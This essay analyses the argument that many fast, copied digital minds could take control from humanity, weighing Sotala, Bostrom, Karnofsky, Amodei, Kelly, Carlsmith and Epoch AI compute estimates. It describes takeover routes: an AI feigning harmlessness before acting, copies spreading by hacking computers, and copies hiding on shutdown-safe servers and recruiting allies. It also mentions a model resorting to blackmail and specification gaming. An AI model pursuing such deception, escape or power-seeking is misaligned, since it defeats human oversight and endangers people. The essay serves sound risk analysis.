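# Could digital minds take control through speed and numbers? The argument, its critics and the evidence

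## What the argument from speed and numbers says

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), the argument from speed and numbers is that a large population of minds running on computers could take control of the world from humanity, even if none of them were cleverer than a capable person. Supporters point out that a program can be copied in moments and runs faster on a faster machine, then consider what would follow if the program could do the work of a human mind. Critics doubt that the hardware could run enough such minds fast enough, or that thinking achieves much without slow work in the physical world. The idea is older than the language models of the 2020s. The economist Robin Hanson was writing about an economy of copied human minds in 1994, and most of the reasoning was in print by 2012.

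### Digital minds, copies and takeover

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) defines a digital mind as a mind that runs on a computer. It might be an upload, which is a particular human mind moved into software, or an AI that engineers built from scratch and that need not resemble a person. The word "mind" does not imply consciousness here. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom 2014) points out that a machine without any inner experience could still become far better than people at steering the future toward its goals.

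A copy is one running instance of a digital mind. The model is stored as a file, and anyone with enough machines can start many copies from it. The number advantage is how many copies the available hardware can run at the same time. The speed advantage is how many times faster than a person one copy completes the same train of thought.

Takeover means that digital minds gain control over humanity that people cannot reverse. An AI system that escapes its operators' control for a weekend and is then shut down has not taken over. According to a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, regaining lost control can be expensive or even impossible, and experts' views of such a loss range from implausible to likely enough to worry about.

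The argument from speed and numbers addresses whether digital minds could take control. This is often confused with two other questions, whether they would want to and whether they would get the chance. A reader may accept the whole argument and still expect no takeover, either because developers manage to give these systems decent goals or because nobody gives them enough access to machines and money. Whether they would want control depends on how training shapes their behaviour, while their chance of taking it depends on how many copies people run, what they connect them to and how closely they watch them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom doubt that keeping a dangerous AI off the internet would help for long, since other teams would be close behind and might be less careful, but that is a claim about human institutions and competition, and it needs its own evidence.

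Copies that refuse to work together are weaker than copies that do, so anyone who says whether digital minds could take control is also assuming something about what the copies are disposed to do.

### Sotala's list of advantages

The argument can draw on Sotala's paper, which catalogues everything that might favour a digital mind over a human one. He sorted these possible advantages into four groups, and only afterwards considered how much of this would materialise.

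Hardware comes first. People cannot swap their brains for faster ones, while a digital mind can move to a better computer. Sotala distinguished serial power, which makes a single line of thought go faster, from parallel power, which lets more go on at once. A mind with twice the serial power of a brain might live through two seconds for each of ours. Small margins add up: a mind only 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. Parallel power is harder to turn into speed, and Sotala used Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, to show why. If a fraction *f* of a job can be split among *n* processors and the rest cannot, then

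speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If nine tenths of a job can be split among processors, a thousand processors finish it a little under ten times faster than one, and a million barely improve on that, because the last tenth takes as long as before. Sotala added the usual reply, from the computer scientist John Gustafson, that extra processors allow a larger job in the same time, even if they don't finish the same job sooner. For a mind, that could mean pursuing more trains of thought at once or weighing more considerations in a decision.

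One group of advantages, which Sotala called self-improvement, comes from a mind's ability to change how it works. The mind could replace its algorithms with better ones. As an example from ordinary software, he cited a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 coming from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms. A mind could also design new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, or edit out boredom and fatigue. An upload could avoid fatigue without editing if its operators saved a snapshot of it while rested and returned to the snapshot whenever it tired. Before adopting a risky change, a mind could try it on thousands of copies, test them at length, and delete the ones that came out worse.

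Cooperative advantages matter most for an argument about numbers. Raising and training a human worker takes two or three decades, while adding another trained digital mind takes only as long as copying it. Hardware limits how many copies can run, much as food and medicine limit human populations. Sotala made a deliberately cautious estimate that one mind could make 12,000 copies of itself by breaking into other people's computers. He assumed that it did no better than the best malware authors of the day, that home computers had become a hundred times more powerful, and that running one mind took 10¹³ operations per second. Copies could also pass finished skills to each other, and they might misunderstand each other less than people do because they would share the same concepts.

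Copies might also have no separate interests. Large human groups struggle to act for a common goal because each member gains by letting the others do the work, a problem that the economist Mancur Olson analysed in 1965. Copies with one shared set of goals, and no particular attachment to their own survival, would not have this problem. But Sotala cautioned that uploads might cooperate no better than the people they came from. Copying would then mostly drive down their own wages, and he thought this could make copying a disadvantage for them.

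His last group is human handicaps: mental shortcuts that cause errors, a habit of modelling all other minds as human, and a tendency to believe what is socially useful.

Sotala ended by calling the extent to which all this could be realised "an open question". The hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, copying depends on there being enough machines, and nearly everything else depends on minds being easy to understand and modify. The argument from speed and numbers does not need two of the advantages on his list, self-improvement and freedom from human handicaps, so it avoids much of the uncertainty about modifying minds. Some uncertainty remains because Sotala counted perfect cooperation among the advantages that depend on minds being modifiable.

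Sotala also answered an objection from the writer James Bach, who noted that corporations and governments are already agents more powerful than any individual, and who expected AI to strengthen them gradually without any change in kind. Sotala replied that hiring lets organisations do more work at once but doesn't speed up work that must be done in sequence, that organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that small interest groups inside them take control of their goals. The objection is still useful because it offers a human comparison for the advantage of numbers. Many minds have worked together before, with mixed results, but never at fifty times human speed.

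### Bostrom's version and Karnofsky's

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known account of an AI takeover, which includes both speed and numbers. Katja Grace summarised Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence 5* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when more are added or they are better organised. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

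Grace added her own comparison, which helps distinguish speed from numbers. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. She concluded that a fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable crowd can. The crowd needs a task that can be divided, and its members have to communicate with each other.

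Bostrom's route to control, however, depends on quality. In the scenario that Grace's *Superintelligence 8* summarises, researchers build an AI that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. Once it does most of the improving, its abilities increase sharply. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be harmless, and finally acts in the open. By then it has some or all of six "superpowers": amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. The AI ends up with what he called a decisive strategic advantage, which a participant in the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* defined as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

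Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that if the software for general intelligence arrives late, after decades of improvement in computers, there will be a lot of cheap hardware to run it on, a surplus they call a computing overhang. AIs could then quickly outnumber humans, with each mind running perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a person. They give this as one of two reasons why the change might be sudden. The other is self-improvement, which takes the AI far beyond the human level.

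The claim that much greater intelligence brings much greater power is open to dispute. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who observed in his review of the book that brains grew for a long time before humans appeared without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expected the gap between a superintelligent computer and people to be like the gap between people and mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

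Holden Karnofsky's version of the argument does not require AI to be cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so he estimated that its developer, once training was finished, would have enough computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. Those copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the machines they already had. Karnofsky argued that a population close to humanity's in size, with skills like those of highly paid professionals, would threaten civilisation if it were hostile. He compared it to a huge and fast-growing nation of skilled people on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation using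 only the internet.

Karnofsky used "defeat" literally, to mean that people end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. He set aside the question of why AI systems would attempt this and asked readers to suppose that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. That is a fair way to examine whether they could succeed, but it assumes that the copies would cooperate, and he gave no evidence for that. He also gave a sketch, which he called speculative, of how a large population of copies might take control by finding servers safe from shutdown, recruiting human allies and acquiring weapons.

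The two versions can fail for different reasons. Bostrom's is weakened if self-improvement stalls, or if Davis is right about intelligence and power. A shortage of hardware weakens it less, because one sufficiently capable AI might be enough. Karnofsky's doesn't need self-improvement to continue. It is weakened if running a copy costs much more than he estimated, or if hundreds of millions of remote workers can't get much done without the cooperation of people and machines in the physical world. It also doesn't require a sudden leap. Sotala had already complained that debates about an overnight explosion of intelligence distract from a slower danger, in which digital minds stay fairly weak for years until a breakthrough in hardware or software shifts the balance of power in their favor.

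### Amodei's country of geniuses

In 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, restated much of this as a description of something he expected to build, possibly soon. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay. Amodei wrote that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of instances of it, based on the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work independently or collaborate as people do, perhaps with groups of them specially trained for particular tasks. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. For him the key question was whether it would choose to, and he rejected the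 view that AI systems will inevitably seek power as firmly as the view that they never could.

Amodei's scenario includes numbers, speed and cooperation, but his geniuses are also supposed to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, which puts it somewhere between Karnofsky's and Bostrom's. Some of its appeal may therefore come from their intelligence rather than their speed and numbers. His figures for speed also vary. He first defines the geniuses as working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A few pages later, a thought experiment describes a country of 50 million whose members operate hundreds of times faster than humans, yet the same passage has them taking ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. If thinking time multiplied, 50 million minds at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 500 million people, which is not far from Karnofsky's starting population.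 Amdahl's law gives reason to doubt that multiplication for any job that is hard to divide.

Amodei cautions that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the AI works with, may limit the speed he gives. This caveat is important because a copy that thinks a hundred times faster than a chemist still has to wait for the reaction to finish.

### Five premises

None of these writers lists the argument's premises, but its strongest form, assembled from their versions, rests on five claims. The claims about speed and numbers are connected because both depend on the same machines. An operator may have to give up some of one to get more of the other, and a smaller population might make up for its size by thinking faster. The other three claims concern cooperation, real-world results and the race against human defences, and a shortfall in any of these can't be offset in the same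 way.

1. **The hardware can run very many copies.** Sotala's cautious estimate was 12,000 and Karnofsky's was several hundred million, a gap that comes from different assumptions about what one mind costs to run and how much hardware it can get.
2. **Each copy can think much faster than a person.** Muehlhauser and Bostrom entertained factors of thousands or millions, and Amodei 10 to 100. Karnofsky's version would get by with human speed, though it would lose the advantage of acting before people can react.
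3. **The copies cooperate.** They have to share a goal and also be able to divide work among themselves without losing most of the gain to coordination.
4. **More and faster thinking yields real-world results.** Amodei's caveat applies here, as does the charge of "thinkism", the writer Kevin Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems without experiments and work in the world.
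5. **Those results outmatch human defences before people respond.** People can switch off servers, and they have armies, police and AI systems of their own. The copies would need to become too strong or too well hidden to stop while most people still saw no reason to try.

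## What evidence the argument needs

No population of digital minds has ever tried to take control of the world, so there are no past attempts to study. That makes it easy to accept too little evidence for the five premises, or to demand evidence that nobody could supply. Readers can better judge future measurements if they decide beforehand what would count as evidence.

### Possible, plausible and probable

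People discussing AI takeover easily shift between calling it possible, plausible and probable, but these claims need very different support.

To show that takeover is possible, a writer needs only to describe a way it could happen that is self-consistent and obeys the laws of physics. This doesn't show that takeover is likely, since many things that are possible in this sense never happen. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith repeats a comparison of Bostrom's. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Physics therefore doesn't limit a digital mind to the speed of a brain. But one processor cycle does far less than one thought, so the comparison leaves open how fast any real system would think.

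Calling takeover plausible means that a well-informed person should take it into account when deciding what to do. The claim needs some support for every premise from systems that people can examine now, and a reason to expect that this evidence will also apply to larger and later systems. Strong evidence against any one premise is enough to defeat the claim, even if the other four seem well supported.

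Anyone who calls takeover probable has to defend a chance above one half over a stated period. The argument from speed and numbers can't justify such a figure alone, because it is mainly about ability. Evidence for the five premises could at most show that such a population would be able to take over. The claim that takeover is probable also needs evidence about motive and opportunity.

### Kelly's five assumptions

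Kevin Kelly, who coined "thinkism", accepted in 2017 that takeover might be possible and denied that anyone had made it plausible. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he wrote that the scenario of a takeover by superhuman AI contains five assumptions with no evidence behind them:

1. AI is already becoming smarter than people, at an exponential rate.
2. Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own.
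3. They can make human intelligence in silicon.
4. Intelligence can expand without limit.
5. Once superintelligence arrives, it can solve most of our problems.

Kelly granted that these might prove true one day. Until then, he thought, believing in the takeover was closer to religion than to science.

The argument from speed and numbers does not need everything on this list. It doesn't need unlimited intelligence, because Karnofsky's copies are no cleverer than a capable person, or exponential growth, as long as AI eventually reaches the level of a skilled remote worker. Kelly objected to general-purpose intelligence because engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. That is less of a problem for a population than for a single mind, because a population can contain specialists.

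Kelly's third assumption matters more. In theory any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, and people often infer that a computer could run a human mind. Kelly pointed out that the theory assumes unlimited memory and time. Real machines have neither, so a mind on very different hardware may run slower than a brain or cost too much to run. He concluded that only something like living tissue would produce very human-like thought. The argument could still hold if he is right about that, because it requires only that copies do a person's work, not that they think as a person does. But it fails if the copies turn out to be too slow or too expensive, since its first two premises are that copies are cheap and fast. Anyone with access to the hardware can measure both cost and speed.

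The fifth assumption is what Kelly called thinkism, and his criticism of it challenges the premise that more thinking yields real-world results.

Kelly did not think speed and numbers were the strange part of the scenario. He listed about two dozen kinds of mind that people might build or meet, and he called a mind like ours that answers faster the easiest to imagine. His list also included a mind that can make many exact clones of itself and a global supermind made of millions of dumb minds.

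He also offered five counter-claims that he thought had better evidence, but the evidence for them is uneven. He supported the claim that intelligence is not a single scale with two observations, that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus from least to most intelligent, and that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns. His case that intelligence has limits is an argument from analogy, of a kind he would not accept from the other side. He reasoned that temperature, space and speed are finite, so reason probably is too, and then asked what evidence we have that the limit isn't us. He also wrote that only the resources going into AI, not its performance, were growing exponentially. That claim was about the systems of 2017 and would need to be checked against newer ones before being used now.

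### The charge that the theory cannot be tested

Kelly complained that evidence was missing. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also argued, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that some believers in AI doom have arranged their theory so that evidence can't count against it. They were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, so they have a stake in the debate.

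Barnett and colleagues accepted that it would be unreasonable to ask for an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. They argued instead that a prediction about superintelligence deserves belief only if it follows from a theory that is supported by other evidence. If a theory makes predictions only about superintelligence, and none about earlier systems, nobody can test it until it is too late to matter. They called such a theory "functionally unfalsifiable".

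Yudkowsky and Soares hold that present training methods will give AI systems alien preferences, and that such systems will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. Their online appendix lists six kinds of evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" and others that drove users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the cases fit human drives better than alien ones. They also note that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies trained the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is logically possible but not plausible without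 specific evidence.

The comparison with the colleague is not quite fair, since nobody spent months rewarding the colleague for handing out cookies. When training strongly rewards friendly behaviour, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and a theory of human-like drives both predict friendly behaviour, so misbehaviour that appears despite the training is more informative. But Yudkowsky and Soares need to say in advance which misbehaviour, and how much of it, their theory predicts and the other does not.

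The charge hardly applies to the first two premises of the argument from speed and numbers. People can count chips, time a model on a job and work out what a copy costs to run. The argument also has consequences for existing systems. If running costs fall, the same machines should hold more copies, and extra copies should shorten any job that divides well. If these predictions fail for hundreds of copies, there is little reason to trust them for hundreds of millions.

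The complaint applies only partly to cooperation. Researchers can test whether copies divide work efficiently, but whether the copies would share a goal that sets them against people is a question about motives, and there the complaint applies in full. Researchers can also test whether thinking yields real-world results, although the answers come slowly. The complaint is strongest against the last premise, because nobody can stage a trial takeover of the world. The available tests are smaller contests, with different defenders from those a real attempt would face.

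Supporters could still make the argument untestable by answering every disappointing result with the claim that later copies will be faster and more numerous. To avoid this, they need to say beforehand roughly how many copies, at what speed, would be enough to take control.

### What a missing sign is worth

One reader, commenting on a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a future system logically implies certain risks, the reader argued, the fact that nobody has observed them doesn't refute the argument. This has some merit, since an argument can be valid without an experiment to support it. But its conclusion is only as secure as its premises, and logic alone can't settle factual premises about running costs or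 teamwork.

Another commenter noted that early humans were already more intelligent than other animals but less powerful, until one further step in intelligence suddenly changed that. On this view, there could be few warning signs until very late. The analogy fits an argument about intelligence better than one about numbers, because companies build up computing hardware over years and others can watch them do it. An exception is the computing overhang that Muehlhauser and Bostrom described, in which the hardware already exists when the right software arrives, so the population of digital minds could jump in days.

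In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Rose Hadshar, working with the research group AI Impacts, looked for early signs of this kind. She examined experiments and theoretical arguments and interviewed six AI researchers, none of them sceptical of the risk. She judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". She found plenty of specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. For example, an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game scored best by going round in circles, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. Hadshar knew of no convincing case, as of 2023, of an AI system seeking power in the real world. She suggested that the systems of the time might have been too weak to show it, or might not have pursued goals consistently enough.

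Having no cases to draw on, Hadshar relied on theory, including mathematical proofs that gaining power is useful for a wide range of goals. The philosopher David Thorstad has since disputed how much such proofs establish, and *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to them. Victoria Krakovna, one of Hadshar's interviewees, guessed that she gave theory 60 per cent of the weight and examples 40, but said she was "pulling this out of the air a little bit".

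Hadshar's review is also mostly about motives. She excluded the claims that AI systems will become capable enough to be dangerous and that their power-seeking would succeed in disempowering humanity. The argument from speed and numbers is meant to support those claims, so her verdict doesn't apply to it.

Probability theory gives a rule for how much a missing sign should matter. Let *a* be the chance that people would have seen the sign by now if the theory were true, and *b* the chance if it were false. When the sign fails to appear,

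new odds = old odds × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*).

Suppose the sign is that a hundred copies of a digital mind finish a large project far sooner than ten do. A supporter might put the chance of seeing this by now at 80 per cent if the argument is sound and 20 per cent if it isn't. If nobody has seen it, the odds that the argument is sound fall to a quarter of what they were, so someone who began at even odds should now put the chance at one in five. But if the chance of seeing the sign by now was 10 per cent either way, its absence changes nothing, because missing evidence counts against a theory only to the extent that the theory made that evidence more likely.

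By the same rule, good behaviour is weak evidence for either side. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after its release because seizing power wasn't yet worth the risk of detection. If so, a dangerous system is about as likely to behave well as a safe one. This is another reason to separate ability from motive, because a system may be able to hide its goals, but it is much harder to hide how many copies a data centre can hold.

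### Waiting for proof

People also disagree about who has to prove what before anyone acts. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compare waiting until the danger is visible to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already in flames. They add that safety work might take longer than developing the dangerous systems, in which case even a distant threat leaves no time to spare. Their survey sorts sceptical arguments by type of mistake, which assumes that the arguments are mistaken, but the point about timing doesn't depend on that assumption. A commenter on the forum similarly argued for stopping well before the point of no return, since nobody should expect to know where it is.

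Barnett and colleagues think there is time to learn from mistakes. Engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing them and fixing what went wrong, and developers have made language models much more controllable in the same way. They see no sharp line between AI too weak to resist people and AI too strong to stop. They expect a long period in between, when systems are about as hard to control as a large company and people could notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the fixes will have to work the first time they are used on a system that could take control. The disagreement therefore depends on how long the middle period lasts. A gradual build-up of hardware would lengthen it, and a sudden hardware overhang could almost eliminate it.

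The cost of acting matters as well as the evidence. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if

(reduction in the chance of the loss) × (size of the loss) > (cost of the precaution).

A measure that costs a billion dollars and might prevent a trillion-dollar loss is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of that loss by more than one in a thousand. Cheap measures, such as keeping records of how many copies of an AI are running, therefore need far less evidence than a worldwide halt to AI development. An anonymous researcher whom Hadshar cites said the best objection raised by clever people was that the evidence for AI risk is weaker and more speculative than the kind people normally use to judge policies, "at least really expensive policies". The researcher agreed that weaker, more speculative evidence is easier to fake.

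Precaution also has a well-known weakness. If the possible loss is the whole future of humanity, the formula will justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable threat. It is reliable only when there is evidence for the probability of the threat and for how much the precaution would lower it. The possible size of a disaster doesn't make it more likely, though it may be a good reason to investigate early.

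Sceptics also need evidence for their numbers. One commenter on the forum put the chance that any single being, human or AI, would dominate all others within ten years at less than 0.001 per cent, citing as support that Elon Musk's fortune equals about half a per cent of the value of the world's listed companies. The commenter called this bound "just a guess", and it covers only domination by one agent, not by a large population of copies acting together. Other commenters wrote at length about whose salary depended on which answer, which did not help settle the question because both sides had paid advocates.

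### Multiplying the premises

An argument with five premises is less certain than any one of them. If the premises are independent, so that learning that one is true makes no difference to the others, the chance that all five hold is the product of their separate chances. Five premises at 0.8 each give

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Someone who finds every premise likely should therefore still think the argument will probably fail. If each premise has a probability of 0.5, the probability that all of them hold is about 0.03.

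But premises of this kind are rarely independent. The chance that they all hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second *given that the first is true*, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress stays strong for decades. If it does, each premise has a 0.9 chance of being true, and if it stalls, only 0.1. Each premise still has a 0.5 chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is about 0.30, nearly ten times the figure for independent premises, because strong progress makes all of them likely together.

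Dependence between the premises can also lower their combined probability. Copies compete for hardware, so a world with as many copies as possible may not have the fastest minds. Hundreds of millions of copies might also alarm people into strengthening their defences, so the first premise coming true could make the last less likely.

A takeover could also happen by more than one route. If three independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. But extra routes add less to the total if they share an unlikely step. If every route requires the copies to cooperate, and the chance of cooperation is 0.2, the total can't exceed 0.2 however many routes there are.

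Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy give a different answer to the objection that the argument depends on a long chain of "ifs". They say that AI already does harm, and that even a benign machine would be a disaster in the wrong hands. Both claims may be true, but neither involves a takeover by digital minds, so estimating the chance of a takeover still means multiplying the probabilities of all the "ifs".

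### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith applied this method to a full argument, estimating how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what power over people would gain them. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so his figures already allow for dependence between premises, at least in principle.

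| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
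| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Speed and numbers mainly affect the probability in the fifth row. Carlsmith included more computing power, which allows a system to run more copies or run them faster, among the things that would help it to win. He also thought it far from certain that a system which caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would go on to disempower everyone. If evidence raised that row to 100 per cent and the others stayed the same, his total would rise from 5 per cent to about 13. If evidence lowered it to 10 per cent, the total would fall to a little over 1. Even proving the argument from speed and numbers would therefore leave most of his doubt in place, because most of it comes from the other rows.

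He didn't put much trust in the total. It ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He warned that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true when they estimate the later ones, and that adding premises tends to lower the total because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. He also called his figure a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. He noted a possible bias in the other direction too, since most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

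Nate Soares, one of the writers Barnett and colleagues criticised, replied to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but called that figure "much too low". According to the forecaster Eli Lifland, Soares objected to treating catastrophe as requiring every premise to hold, when it may be more natural to think of many separate ways to fail. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland himself objected that Carlsmith framed the problem as avoiding a catastrophe rather than as reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought this might bias Carlsmith and his readers towards estimates that are too low.

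The framing changes the result of the multiplication. Suppose that safety needs five things to go right, each with a chance of 0.8. Multiplying these gives a 0.33 chance of safety and a 0.67 chance of disaster, yet the same numbers made takeover look unlikely when the five things were steps towards it. Carlsmith anticipated part of this problem and restated his argument in an appendix with fewer premises and in positive terms, keeping his probabilities consistent. Which framing is right depends on whether machines would need many things to go well to take over, or people would need many things to go well to stop them. For speed and numbers, that depends mostly on how strong human defences are.

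Even the highest probability Carlsmith tries is below one half, so he makes a case only that takeover is plausible. Soares wants a much higher probability, and to support it he has to supply evidence that Carlsmith lacked or show that the premises depend on each other more than Carlsmith allowed.

### Tests for the five premises

The most useful observations are those that supporters and critics of the argument would have predicted differently. For each premise, there is at least one such observation that would support it and at least one that would count against it. Most of these observations involve systems that are far from being able to take control.

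| Premise | An observation that would support it | An observation that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware can run very many copies | Measured running costs imply that existing chips could hold many millions of copies, each doing a skilled person's work | As AI takes on harder work, each copy needs so much computing power that the same chips hold only thousands |
| Each copy can think much faster than a person | Copies finish week-long professional jobs in an hour or two, at equal quality, while many others run on the same machines | The speed advantage mostly disappears once operators fill the machines with copies, or count the time spent on checking and redoing work |
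| The copies cooperate | A thousand copies finish a large project much sooner than a hundred, and keep to a shared goal when individual copies could gain by abandoning it | Beyond a few dozen copies, extra ones add more confusion than progress, or copies with different instructions work against each other |
| More and faster thinking yields real-world results | Laboratories and factories that add AI thinking, with the same staff and equipment, deliver working products several times faster | Designs and proposals multiply while the rate of finished products barely changes |
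| Those results outmatch human defences before people respond | In realistic exercises, copies keep control of machines and money for weeks against alert defenders who have AI of their own | Defenders keep finding and shutting down such groups within hours, even as the groups become larger and faster |

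## How many copies the hardware can run

To estimate how many copies hardware can run, researchers divide the computing power available by the computing power one mind needs. They measure both in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs each second. Outsiders can estimate the computing power available to the largest AI companies to within a factor of about two. Estimates of what one mind needs differ by a factor of hundreds, which causes most of the disagreement about how many copies could run.

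### Karnofsky's sum

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from a short calculation in the footnotes of his Cold Takes post. He supposed that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy of it would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The computation that went into training could then run copies for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. A developer that spent a year on training could switch the same machines to running copies and keep 300 million of them going for the next year. If the training took only 100 days, the machines must be faster, and they could run more than a billion copies at once.

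The number of copies is inversely proportional to the computation each one needs. If one copy needs ten times as much, the same total computation can run 30 million copies for a year. If it needs a thousand times as much, the number falls to 300,000.

Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of human-level AI by comparison with biology. He chose values consistent with human-level AI arriving early, around 2036. He assumed that running it would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that the training run would be about ten times larger than the report expected to be possible by that year. Both assumptions raise the number of copies, but he notes that the report's central assumptions would raise it further, because under them human-level AI arrives later and needs more training. His starting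 population would be equal to about 6 per cent of the world's 5 billion people of working age, and he thought it could quickly grow into the billions.

### Counting tokens

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, instead used existing machines to estimate how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5, then the company's newest model. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does as much work as one person, on tasks the AI can do.

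Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Epoch AI inferred from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a standard unit.) Chips typically achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak output when running models, so these could perform about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies that the chips could process somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

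Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from how much people used GPT-5. ChatGPT was probably sending 4 billion messages a day at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and outside software that calls on GPT-5 might add a quarter, for a total of about 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median estimate of 19 trillion.

The next step is to find how many tokens make up a person's working day. Epoch AI assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. That gives

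19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers.

But this assumes that one GPT-5 token does as much as one token of human thought, and it may do more or less. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, but it uses many more than a person on other work. So Epoch AI also used results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on software tasks and compares their performance with how long the tasks take people. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would match the daily work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

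Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but a tiny fraction of the world's workforce.

### Why the brain gives a smaller number

Earlier estimates often divided the available computing power by that of a human brain, which many put at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For OpenAI's hardware, this gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls that around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figure of 7 million is about 70 times larger. Part of the 70-fold gap arises because the brain-based figure is based on round-the-clock work and the token-based figure on eight-hour days. Using eight-hour shifts for both raises the brain-based figure to about 350,000, a twentieth of 7 million.

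| How to measure a person's working day | Computation per day's work | Workers on OpenAI's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking in words, 240,000 tokens | about 10¹⁷ FLOP | 80 million |
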